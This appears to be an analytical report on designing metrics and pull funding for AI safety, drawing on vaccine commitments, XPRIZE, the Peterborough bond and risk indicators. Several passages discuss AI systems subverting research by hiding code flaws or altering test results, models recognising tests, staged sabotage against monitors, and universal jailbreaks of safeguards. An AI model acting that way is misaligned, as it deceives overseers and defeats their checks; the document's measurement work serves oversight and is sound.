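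Another objection is that problems with good metrics may no longer need prizes, because AI agents can already work on them. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents nearly closed the performance gap on chat data for about $18,000, so a prize of millions for the same score would have vastly overpaid. Supporters reply that agents do best when every attempt earns a slightly better or worse score, while prizes suit goals that people can state exactly but don't know how to approach, such as a mathematical proof that an AI system has some desirable property. As agents improve, they may become able to reach these goals too. A funder could test this by first giving agents a modest budget to attempt the goal, then offering the prize only if they fail.

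### What the vaccine commitment could specify

The standard example of a successful purchase commitment is the one for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for the scheme, which launched in 2009. Any manufacturer could qualify by supplying a vaccine that met set standards of safety and effectiveness for low-income countries, and donors then topped up the price of the first doses. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified, and CGD reports that they had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

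The donors could write this target because much of the work was already done. Companies were selling pneumococcal vaccines in rich countries, regulators knew how to test them, and a dose is easy to count and price. The bacteria also change much more slowly than AI models. A donor who wanted to buy a tool for finding hidden goals in AI models would have no accepted test to cite, and a tool that worked on this year's models might fail on next year's.

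Even here, the number of lives saved measures the benefit of the vaccines rather than the effect of the commitment, since some of the vaccines would probably have reached poor countries anyway, though perhaps later or at a higher price.

Only a handful of such commitments have followed in 17 years. CGD blames their size, the time it takes to design them and the shortage of institutions that can run them. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would hold the money, standardise contracts and arrange independent verification. The bank would make a funder's promise more credible, but somebody would still have to define each product.

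### The XPRIZE that nobody won

Supporters of safety prizes also cite a contest that went wrong at XPRIZE, an organisation that runs large prize competitions. In their account, XPRIZE changed the rules midway and many teams left. Several of the remaining teams then passed an objective rubric but failed subjective judging, and nobody won the grand prize.

XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion was a $15 million competition launched in 2020 to find alternatives to chicken breast and fish fillet. According to AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand*, a rule change gave the contest's main sponsor 90 days of first refusal over teams' future investment and licensing deals, which made it hard for the teams to raise money elsewhere. The change did not concern scoring, though the judging was not entirely clear-cut. Several of the best-known companies withdrew in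 early 2023.

Six teams reached the finals in Abu Dhabi in July 2024. Finalists say that every team passed every pass/fail test, and that under the guidelines the three highest-scoring teams should then have won. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, said that no team had met the minimum scores. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum. The scores covered nutrition, environmental footprint and economic viability as well as taste, so the teams did not fail on subjective grounds alone. The dispute was over whether a team had to reach a certain score or only beat the others.

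XPRIZE (2024) announced in October that the teams "came close" but that none had won the grand prize. It noted that its judges, who included food scientists, chefs and business experts (The National, 2024), had sole discretion over whether to declare a winner. This discretion protects a funder from paying for a product that meets the written rules but misses their purpose, but it also makes the prize worth less to contestants. A team with a one in six chance at the $7 million first prize might value that chance at about $1.2 million. If the team also thinks there is an even chance that the judges will award nothing, the value drops to $0.6 million. One finalist told AgFunderNews that the team would not have entered if it had known how the contest would be judged.

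The criteria affected the products too. One contestant said that matching the protein level of meat could make a product taste worse, and that many teams had used up resources on something that suited the competition but wasn't ready for the market. XPRIZE lists among the contest's achievements that every team matched the protein content.

A prize can go unclaimed without this kind of quarrel if it is clear that nobody reached the goal. In 2004, DARPA, an American defence research agency, offered $1 million for a self-driving car that could complete a 142-mile desert course. No car finished. DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the next year.

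### Paying for fewer reconvictions

Prizes like DARPA's reward something that did not exist before, so there is little doubt about what would have happened without the winner. Social programmes, and many safety measures, aim to change a number that also moves for other reasons. The first social impact bond, at Peterborough prison in England, is a well-documented attempt to address this problem. In these bonds, investors pay for a service, and a government or charity repays them with a return if the service achieves a set result.

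From 2010, the bond paid for a mentoring and support service for men leaving Peterborough after sentences of less than a year. The metric was the number of times a man was reconvicted in court for offences in the year after release. The original plan was to follow three cohorts of about 1,000 men. Investors would receive an early payment if reconvictions in any one cohort were at least 10% lower than in a comparison group, or a payment at the end if the reduction across all cohorts was at least 7.5%:

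reduction = 1 − (average reconvictions, Peterborough / average reconvictions, comparison group).

Cave, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, explain that the comparison group was meant to remove the effect of outside events such as changes in sentencing policy or the economy. Suppose that 100 men leaving Peterborough used to have 160 reconvictions in a year, and that milder sentencing then cuts the rate by 10% at every prison, which brings Peterborough's figure down to 144. If the contract had set a fixed target of 148, 7.5% below the old figure, investors would have been paid even if the service had done nothing. If national rates had instead risen by 10%, Peterborough's expected figure would have been 176. A service that held it at 160 would have prevented one reconviction in eleven, but investors would have received nothing under the fixed target.

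The assessors drew the comparison men from other prisons, but they could not use everyone released at the same time. Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014), in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, found that men leaving Peterborough were already less likely to reoffend because of features such as their age and number of past convictions. A direct comparison would have credited the service with this difference. The assessors therefore used a statistical model to estimate, from each man's background and criminal record, how likely someone like him was to have come from Peterborough. They matched each of 936 Peterborough men with ten men from other prisons who had similar estimates. They did this without seeing who had been reconvicted, so they couldn't choose matches that favoured either side.

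The contract counted every eligible man, including those who refused help, because a provider paid only for its clients could have picked the easiest ones. Matching can't remove differences that the records don't show, such as local policing. In a trial run on men released in 2008, before the service existed, Peterborough men averaged 1.64 reconvictions and their matches 1.71. This 4% difference could have been due to chance, but it was more than half the reduction the contract required.

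The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* reports that reconvictions were 8.4% lower in the first cohort and 9.7% lower in the second, so neither triggered the early payment. The combined reduction was 9.0%, and the investors were paid.

Dorsett (2017) casts doubt on that result in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, reporting that a later team could not reproduce the first cohort's 8.4% and got 2.6%. Averaging 2.6% with the second cohort's 9.7% would have given about 6%, too little to trigger payment. Dorsett also tested a change the assessors made between the cohorts. For the first cohort, a man released from another prison moved into the Peterborough group if he later served a short sentence there, which added repeat offenders to that group. For the second, only his first release counted.

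| Estimate | First cohort | Second cohort | Combined | At least 7.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 8.4% | 9.7% | 9.0% | yes |
| Dorsett, original definition | 7.0% | 6.7% | about 6.9% | no |
| Dorsett, revised definition | 7.4% | 12.7% | about 10.1% | yes |

The combined figures in the last two rows are simple averages. Dorsett used a slightly different set of prisons, so his estimates are not directly comparable with the official ones, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. For the first cohort, his 95% interval ran from a reduction of about 17% to an increase of 3%. With so much uncertainty, the choice between reasonable definitions could decide whether investors got their money back.

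Dorsett's figures also show why the contract needed a comparison group. Under the revised definition, average reconvictions were 1.31 in both Peterborough cohorts but rose from 1.41 to 1.50 in the matched groups. The Peterborough figures alone would have shown no improvement from one cohort to the next. Some of the rise may have come from differences between the men in the two cohorts, since the assessors matched each cohort separately.

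The third cohort never became part of the bond. After a national reform introduced supervision for all short-sentence prisoners, the ministry paid an ordinary fee for the remaining service. Webster (2017) notes that the reform also made it impossible to judge the service against a control group. A safety contract would also lose its control group if every AI developer adopted the safeguard being tested.

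Supporters of pull funding hope it will produce new ideas as well as results. Civil Society's *Peterborough SIB did not foster innovation, evaluation finds* reports that an official evaluation called the pilot a success but did not find that it had necessarily encouraged innovation.

### Targets that are too easy

Thorne and Dreux Frotté, in *Education Impact Bonds*, examined 361 targets in 120 such bonds and found little support for critics' suspicion that investors push for easy targets to make sure they are repaid. Only 12% of the targets rewarded outputs, while 26% rewarded immediate outcomes and 62% rewarded later ones, which a provider controls less. Of the 34 bonds with public financial data, 91% paid more for later results.

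But their study classified the kind of result, not how high the target was set. An exam pass counts as an ambitious outcome even if nearly all the pupils would have passed anyway. The data therefore show that these bonds mostly pay for things that matter, but not that the targets were hard to reach.

The study gives more support to a different worry, that pass-or-fail targets can tempt a provider to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark and neglect those far from it. Of the targets studied, 86% were pass-or-fail. Thorne and Dreux Frotté don't claim that providers neglected anyone in this way, but they recommend counting how often something happens across a whole group, as at Peterborough.

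Many outcome contracts in Britain use a rate card, a list of fixed prices for individual results. Rate cards are cheap to run because they need no comparison group, but the payer may pay for results that would have happened anyway. If a card pays £1,000 per qualification and 70 of 100 young people earn one, the payer owes £70,000. If 60 would have qualified without help, each of the ten extra qualifications costs the payer £7,000.

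GO Lab advises lowering the price to allow for this. A price of about £143 would bring the total payment down to £10,000, or £1,000 for each extra qualification. But the provider would then earn only £143 for helping one more person, which may not cover the cost. Paying £1,000 for each qualification above the comparison group's rate would cost the payer the same and give the provider a much stronger incentive.

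The Educate Girls bond, which paid for girls' schooling in India, used a comparison of this kind. According to GO Lab, learning levels in the programme's schools grew 73% more than in other schools in the bond's last year. If pupils elsewhere gained 10 points, pupils in the programme gained 17.3, and only the extra 7.3 could be credited to it. Paying for the whole gain would have rewarded progress that came from ordinary teaching and from pupils being a year older. A later Indian bond went back to paying per child.

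### A prize for protecting model weights

One of the 2026 proposals would reward a cheap security measure that cuts the risk of stolen model weights by a set percentage. Independent superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, would judge the reduction. The proposal leaves out most of what the Peterborough contract had to settle, although its goal is valuable and its wording seems precise.

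The first problem is that the baseline can change. Suppose the forecasters put the risk of theft at a typical leading developer at 10% a year, and the prize requires a 30% cut, to 7%. By the time a team has built its device, hackers may have better tools, and the risk without the device may be 15%. A device that cuts this by the required 30%, to 10.5%, would still miss a fixed target of 7%. If attackers instead lost interest and the risk fell to 7% on its own, a useless device could win.

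The organisers can avoid this by asking for two forecasts on the same day, one with the device and one without. The second forecast serves as the comparison, and outside trends affect both.

Forecasters may give a lower risk to a developer that has chosen to install the device simply because careful companies buy more security. They should instead estimate the device's effect as if a coin toss had decided who installed it. The rules must also cover inventions whose effects overlap. Suppose either of two devices alone would cut the risk from 10% to 7%, and both together would cut it to 6%. The second to be judged would pass if the forecasters imagined a developer with neither device. If the first were already in use, the second would lower the risk by only one percentage point, or 14%, and fail.

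The proposal is weakest on verification. If the true yearly risks of theft were 10% and 7%, a study would need about 1,350 developer-years in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With ten developers in each group, that would take 135 years, and some thefts would go unnoticed. The forecasters' record on other questions is some evidence of their skill, but nobody could check the forecasts that decided the prize.

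Errors in those forecasts would also favour undeserving entries. For example, 20 devices might each actually cut the risk by 20%, while the 20 forecasters on a panel each typically misjudge the cut by 20 percentage points. If all the errors are independent, there is nearly a one in four chance that the panel's average estimate reaches 30% for at least one device. A larger panel would reduce this chance, but it would not correct an error that all the forecasters shared, such as trusting a persuasive but faulty demonstration.

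A test with real attackers would be easier to verify. The organisers could build two copies of the same server room, install the device in one, and randomly assign 20 teams of hackers to each room to try to steal a dummy file. If 12 teams succeeded without the device and only 4 with it, the success rate would have fallen by two-thirds, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The room without the device would provide the baseline, and the drop could be attributed to the device because nothing else differed between the rooms. The result would still be a proxy, since it would be weak evidence of how the device performs against bribed employees or the methods of a foreign intelligence service.

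Forecasters would be more useful before the contest than after it. They could estimate how much a device that passed such a test would lower the real risk, and the funder could use that estimate to set the size of the prize. If the estimate was wrong, the funder would pay too much or too little, but contestants would still know exactly what they had to do to win.

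## Choosing a set of metrics

Each metric should suit its use. A funder who pays for better security needs a test that contestants can't dispute years later, while a researcher who only wants to know whether safeguards are improving can use a cheaper, rougher one. The clearest published criteria for choosing metrics come from risk modelling, where analysts look for key risk indicators, which are proxies for quantities in a risk model, such as a hacker's chance of success.

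### Criteria for a risk indicator

Anterola and colleagues assessed six candidate indicators using three criteria from earlier work by Murray and colleagues. An indicator should be unsaturated, so that even the best models have room to improve. Other groups should have validated it by repeating the measurement. It should also be directly relevant to the risk, which for cyber risks means testing the steps of a real attack instead of isolated puzzles.

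| Candidate | Room to improve | Independent validation | Relevance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | No (about 93%) | Yes | Partial | Excluded |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Yes (best average 22 steps) | Not yet | High | Main indicator |
| BountyBench | Yes (at most 5 of 47 tasks at the first try) | Yes | Moderate (one stage of an attack) | Secondary |
| CyberGym, all 1,507 tasks | Yes (about 20%) | Partial | High | Possible |
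| CyberGym, OpenAI's subset and harness | No (81.8%) | No | Unknown | Excluded |
| VulnLMP | Unknown | No | Unknown | Excluded |

None of the six fully meets all three criteria. CyberGym appears twice because the full public set leaves plenty of room for improvement, while OpenAI's version leaves little. A judgment about a benchmark therefore applies only to the specific task set and harness used.

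The three criteria leave out some things that matter once people act on a metric. One is separability, or whether testers can use the metric to distinguish two systems despite the noise. Claude Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 tries and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, but two equally able models would show a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. Testers would need about 25 tries per model to reliably distinguish true rates of 20% and 60%.

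Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that a model sets off when the lower end of a confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, so the models don't need to be ranked. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. A model with a 5% chance of success per try therefore has a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50. For this reason, they ask testers to fix the number of tries in advance, along with the harness and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens had improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

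Attribution means identifying what caused a change in the metric. This is difficult with a safety score that rises with general capability, unless someone subtracts the effect of capability. It is also difficult with the network attack metric, because most safety work isn't meant to change how well a model can hack. That metric can still serve as a trigger, but a funder couldn't use the result to decide whether safety researchers had earned a payment.

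The resources a metric requires include the time it takes to get a result, as well as money. How well the metric resists gaming depends on both the test's design and who runs it.

### Fourteen metrics of automated research

Several metrics together can show more than the best single one, because each can help reveal errors in the others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI research has been automated, how automation affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still supervise the work. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

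| Metric | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | How much research AI could take over | Leaked questions, unrealistic tasks |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Choice of people and tasks |
| 3. Share of staged sabotage that monitors catch | Whether monitoring works | Staged attempts may differ from real ones |
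| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight models need | Models that recognise tests |
| 5. Yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Pace of progress | Gains from larger training runs |
| 6. Staff estimates of their speed-up | Which tasks and teams AI helps | People misjudge their own speed |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much depends on AI's advice | Staff may understate it |
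| 8. Researchers' time by activity | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Changes in company priorities |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether review catches errors | Defects that surface late |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight models need in practice | Attempts that nobody detects |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Whether fewer people do and check the work | Funding and hiring cycles |
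| 12. Computing power by use | Growth of AI's work inside the company | Customer demand, better efficiency |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Chip prices, larger training runs |
| 14. Actions AI may take without approval | How much AI may do alone | Practice that differs from the rules |

Companies hold most of the data and would have to collect nearly all of these metrics. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, perhaps publishing only industry totals, because figures for one company could reveal its strategy. Outside organisations could estimate headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources. They could also design the surveys and write the software that tracks researchers' time.

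Computing's share of research spending, or the capital share, is among the easiest to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100%.

The share of a company's spending that goes to computing should rise if AI systems replace researchers, but it also rises when computing becomes more expensive. If a company spends $300 million on computing and $200 million on everything else, the share is 60%. If the price of computing then rises by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 450/650, or 69%. A breakdown of computing power by use would help to explain the rise. Growth in the computing power that AI systems use for work inside the company, especially relative to what customers use, is better evidence of automation than growth in the computing power used for training runs.

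Software would track how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. Review time is also a measure of oversight. If the same staff cut review from 20% to 10% of their hours while AI's output tripled, each piece of output would get, on average, a sixth as much review time as before.

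A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by hiding a flaw in code or altering a test result. Companies would record how severe each attempt was, how they detected it, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The count can fall simply because monitoring gets worse. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents one year and 30 the next, but its monitors catch 80% of staged attempts in the first year and only 40% in the second. Dividing the counts by these shares gives about 50 real attempts in the first year and 75 in the second.

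This correction assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is doubtful if a system is trying to hide. Still, staged tests are already practical. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

### Whether safety work keeps pace

Chan and colleagues recommend three of their metrics for comparing progress in safety and capabilities research. Testers could score AI separately on tasks typical of each field, but most existing tests cover software engineering, so somebody would first have to build more safety tasks. Trials with human teams would give better evidence but cost much more. Staff surveys are the quickest to start. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but if safety and capabilities researchers overestimate by the same factor, the ratio between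 their answers will still be right.

The speed-ups have to be combined with headcounts. Suppose a company has 100 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers, and AI makes the first group twice as fast and the second 1.3 times as fast. Capabilities work grows from 100 to 200 and safety work from 20 to 26, measured in researchers working at the old pace. Safety work therefore falls from 20% of capabilities work to 13%. The company would need 31 safety researchers to restore the old ratio.

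Even a constant ratio might not be enough, because faster progress raises the stakes of each decision and therefore increases the need for oversight. Chan and colleagues also think safety research may be harder to speed up, since its results are harder to measure. Headcounts and speed-ups measure effort, so a company would also need metrics such as the share of serious defects that escape review to see whether results keep pace.

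Most of the 14 metrics measure automation that has already happened, and they might barely change when tracking it matters most. By Amdahl's law, research would go 20 times as fast if AI did 95% of the work instantly and 100 times as fast if it did 99%, so a rise of four percentage points in the automated share would accompany a fivefold acceleration. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, which is a reason to have outsiders check the figures.

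### How the scale changes the answer

Whether one developer is keeping up with another can also depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares a developer with a fixed training budget to one whose spending grows exponentially, where both benefit from better chips and methods. The gap between them eventually closes on any metric with a ceiling, such as the share of tasks completed, because both developers' models approach the same limit. If the metric has no ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. METR's time horizon grows much faster than that.

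The table below applies their constants. The larger developer triples its spending every year, its model's time horizon doubles every seven months, and both developers start level with GPT-4. These figures are illustrative, and the leading models have recently improved faster.

| Years from the start | Time horizon, growing budget | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Gap in success |
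|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51.3% | 29.5% | 21.8 points |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89.1% | 56.3% | 32.8 points |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98.4% | 79.8% | 18.6 points |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92.4% | 7.4 points |

Between years 4 and 8, the gap in success shrinks from 33 points to 7, while the gap in time horizon grows more than a hundredfold, even though both columns come from the same models and the same underlying trend. The fixed-budget model fails 1.4 times as often as the other model in year 2 and 37 times as often in year 8. The success gap also widens before it narrows, so a few years of data could suggest the wrong long-run direction even on a metric with a ceiling.

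Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One gives a model tasks that take a few hours and checks each result. This engineer can gain at most a 100% success rate, and a cheaper model will eventually do nearly as well as a more expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and will keep gaining from the more expensive model. Choosing a metric therefore requires judging which improvements are worth having. A bank that runs a million tasks a day might reasonably care most about the ratio of failures.

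The same judgement affects policy on dangerous abilities. If a model becomes harmful once it can reliably guide a novice through a known procedure, smaller developers will eventually build one that can, and restricting the largest developers only delays the harm. But the largest developers' lead may continue to matter if an attacker has to outdo defenders who are also improving.

AISI measures such gaps in months. In mid-2026 it found that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In the calculation above, the lag grows, with the fixed-budget developer reaching the leader's second-year level 1.6 years late and its fourth-year level 3.3 years late. The two results don't conflict, because developers of open-weight models don't have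 fixed budgets.

Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about tests for misaligned behaviour. Suppose that each year the share of tasks on which models misbehave halves, but the harm per incident triples because models are more capable. After four years, misbehaviour is one-sixteenth as common, but expected harm is about five times as high (3⁴/2⁴). Nobody has measured how fast harm per incident grows, so this example is a reason to interpret the misbehaviour rate carefully, but it doesn't yet give us a better metric.

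### The time needed to break safeguards

The time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards is a promising outcome metric because real attackers would have to spend a similar amount of time. It also has no ceiling, so it can still show improvement when attack success rates are close to zero. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to find jailbreaks that would help with biological misuse. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

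AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The time needed to find one was rising only for certain models and kinds of request, so the 40-fold difference compares two models and does not measure the industry's rate of progress.

Luck has a large effect on such times. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of work. If two experts attacked the same model, one would take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of cases. One attempt on each of two models would therefore barely establish even a 40-fold difference. With ten independent attempts per model, the 95% interval around a ratio of 40 would run from about 16 to 98, and a ratio of 2.5 would be enough to show a real difference.

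The attackers' skill is a confounder if different people attack the old and new models. The same experts should attack both, in random order, because what they learn from the first may help with the second. Their tools can matter even more than their skill. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

| Attacker | Old safeguards | New safeguards | Ratio |
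|---|---|---|---|
| Expert working by hand | 15 minutes | 10 hours | 40 |
| Expert with an automated tool | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 |
| Novice copying a published jailbreak | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 |

All three ratios could be correct for the same pair of models. The last would hold only until the developer blocked the published jailbreak, so a separate metric is needed for how quickly developers make such repairs. For a model with published weights, the relevant cost is the cost of retraining it to remove the safeguards. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect might not survive such retraining.

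Harm also doesn't fall in proportion to the hours an attack requires. Suppose that of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 give up within an hour, another 95 within ten hours, and five continue for months. Raising the required time from 15 minutes to 10 hours would stop most of them. A further 40-fold increase, to 400 hours, would stop at most five more, though those five might be the most dangerous.

A usable definition would state the attackers' experience and tools, whether they know of earlier jailbreaks, how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on, and whether the developer may ban the attackers' accounts during the test. Testers should also report how many harmless requests the model refuses. If no team succeeds in the time allowed, the result is only a lower bound on the time needed to find a jailbreak.

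### Matching metrics to uses

A metric used for tracking most needs separability and low cost, because people repeat the measurement often. A metric used as a trigger has to be relevant to the danger and give a result before release. A metric used for payment needs strong resistance to gaming and strong attribution, which is how well a change in the metric can be credited to safety work. Of the seven metrics below, only expert hours comes close to meeting the requirements for payment, provided that the funder chooses the attackers and has them attack the old safeguards as well. The ratings are rough judgements.

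| Metric | Unsaturated | Validated | Relevant | Separates systems | Attribution | Cost | Hard to game | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on a fixed public test | Often not | Partly | Partly | Poorly near 0% | Weak | Low | No | Tracking, with fresh requests added |
| Full completions of a simulated network attack | Yes, but perhaps not for long | Partly | High for cyber | With about 25 tries per model | Weak | Medium | Partly | Trigger |
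| Expert hours to break safeguards | Yes | Partly | High for misuse | With about ten attempts per model | Good with the same attackers | High | If outsiders choose the attackers | Tracking; payment |
| Misbehaviour rate in replayed real conversations | Yes | Mainly by developers | Medium | Large changes only | Good with the old model as baseline | Medium | Partly | Tracking |
| Reported incidents | Yes | Partly | High for common harms | Poorly | Weak | Low | No | Tracking, mainly to find faults |
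| Computing's share of research spending | Probably | No | Indirect | Unknown | Weak | Low | Partly | Tracking, alongside other metrics |
| Safety staff's speed-up relative to capabilities staff | Yes | No | Indirect | With large surveys | Weak | Low | No | Tracking |
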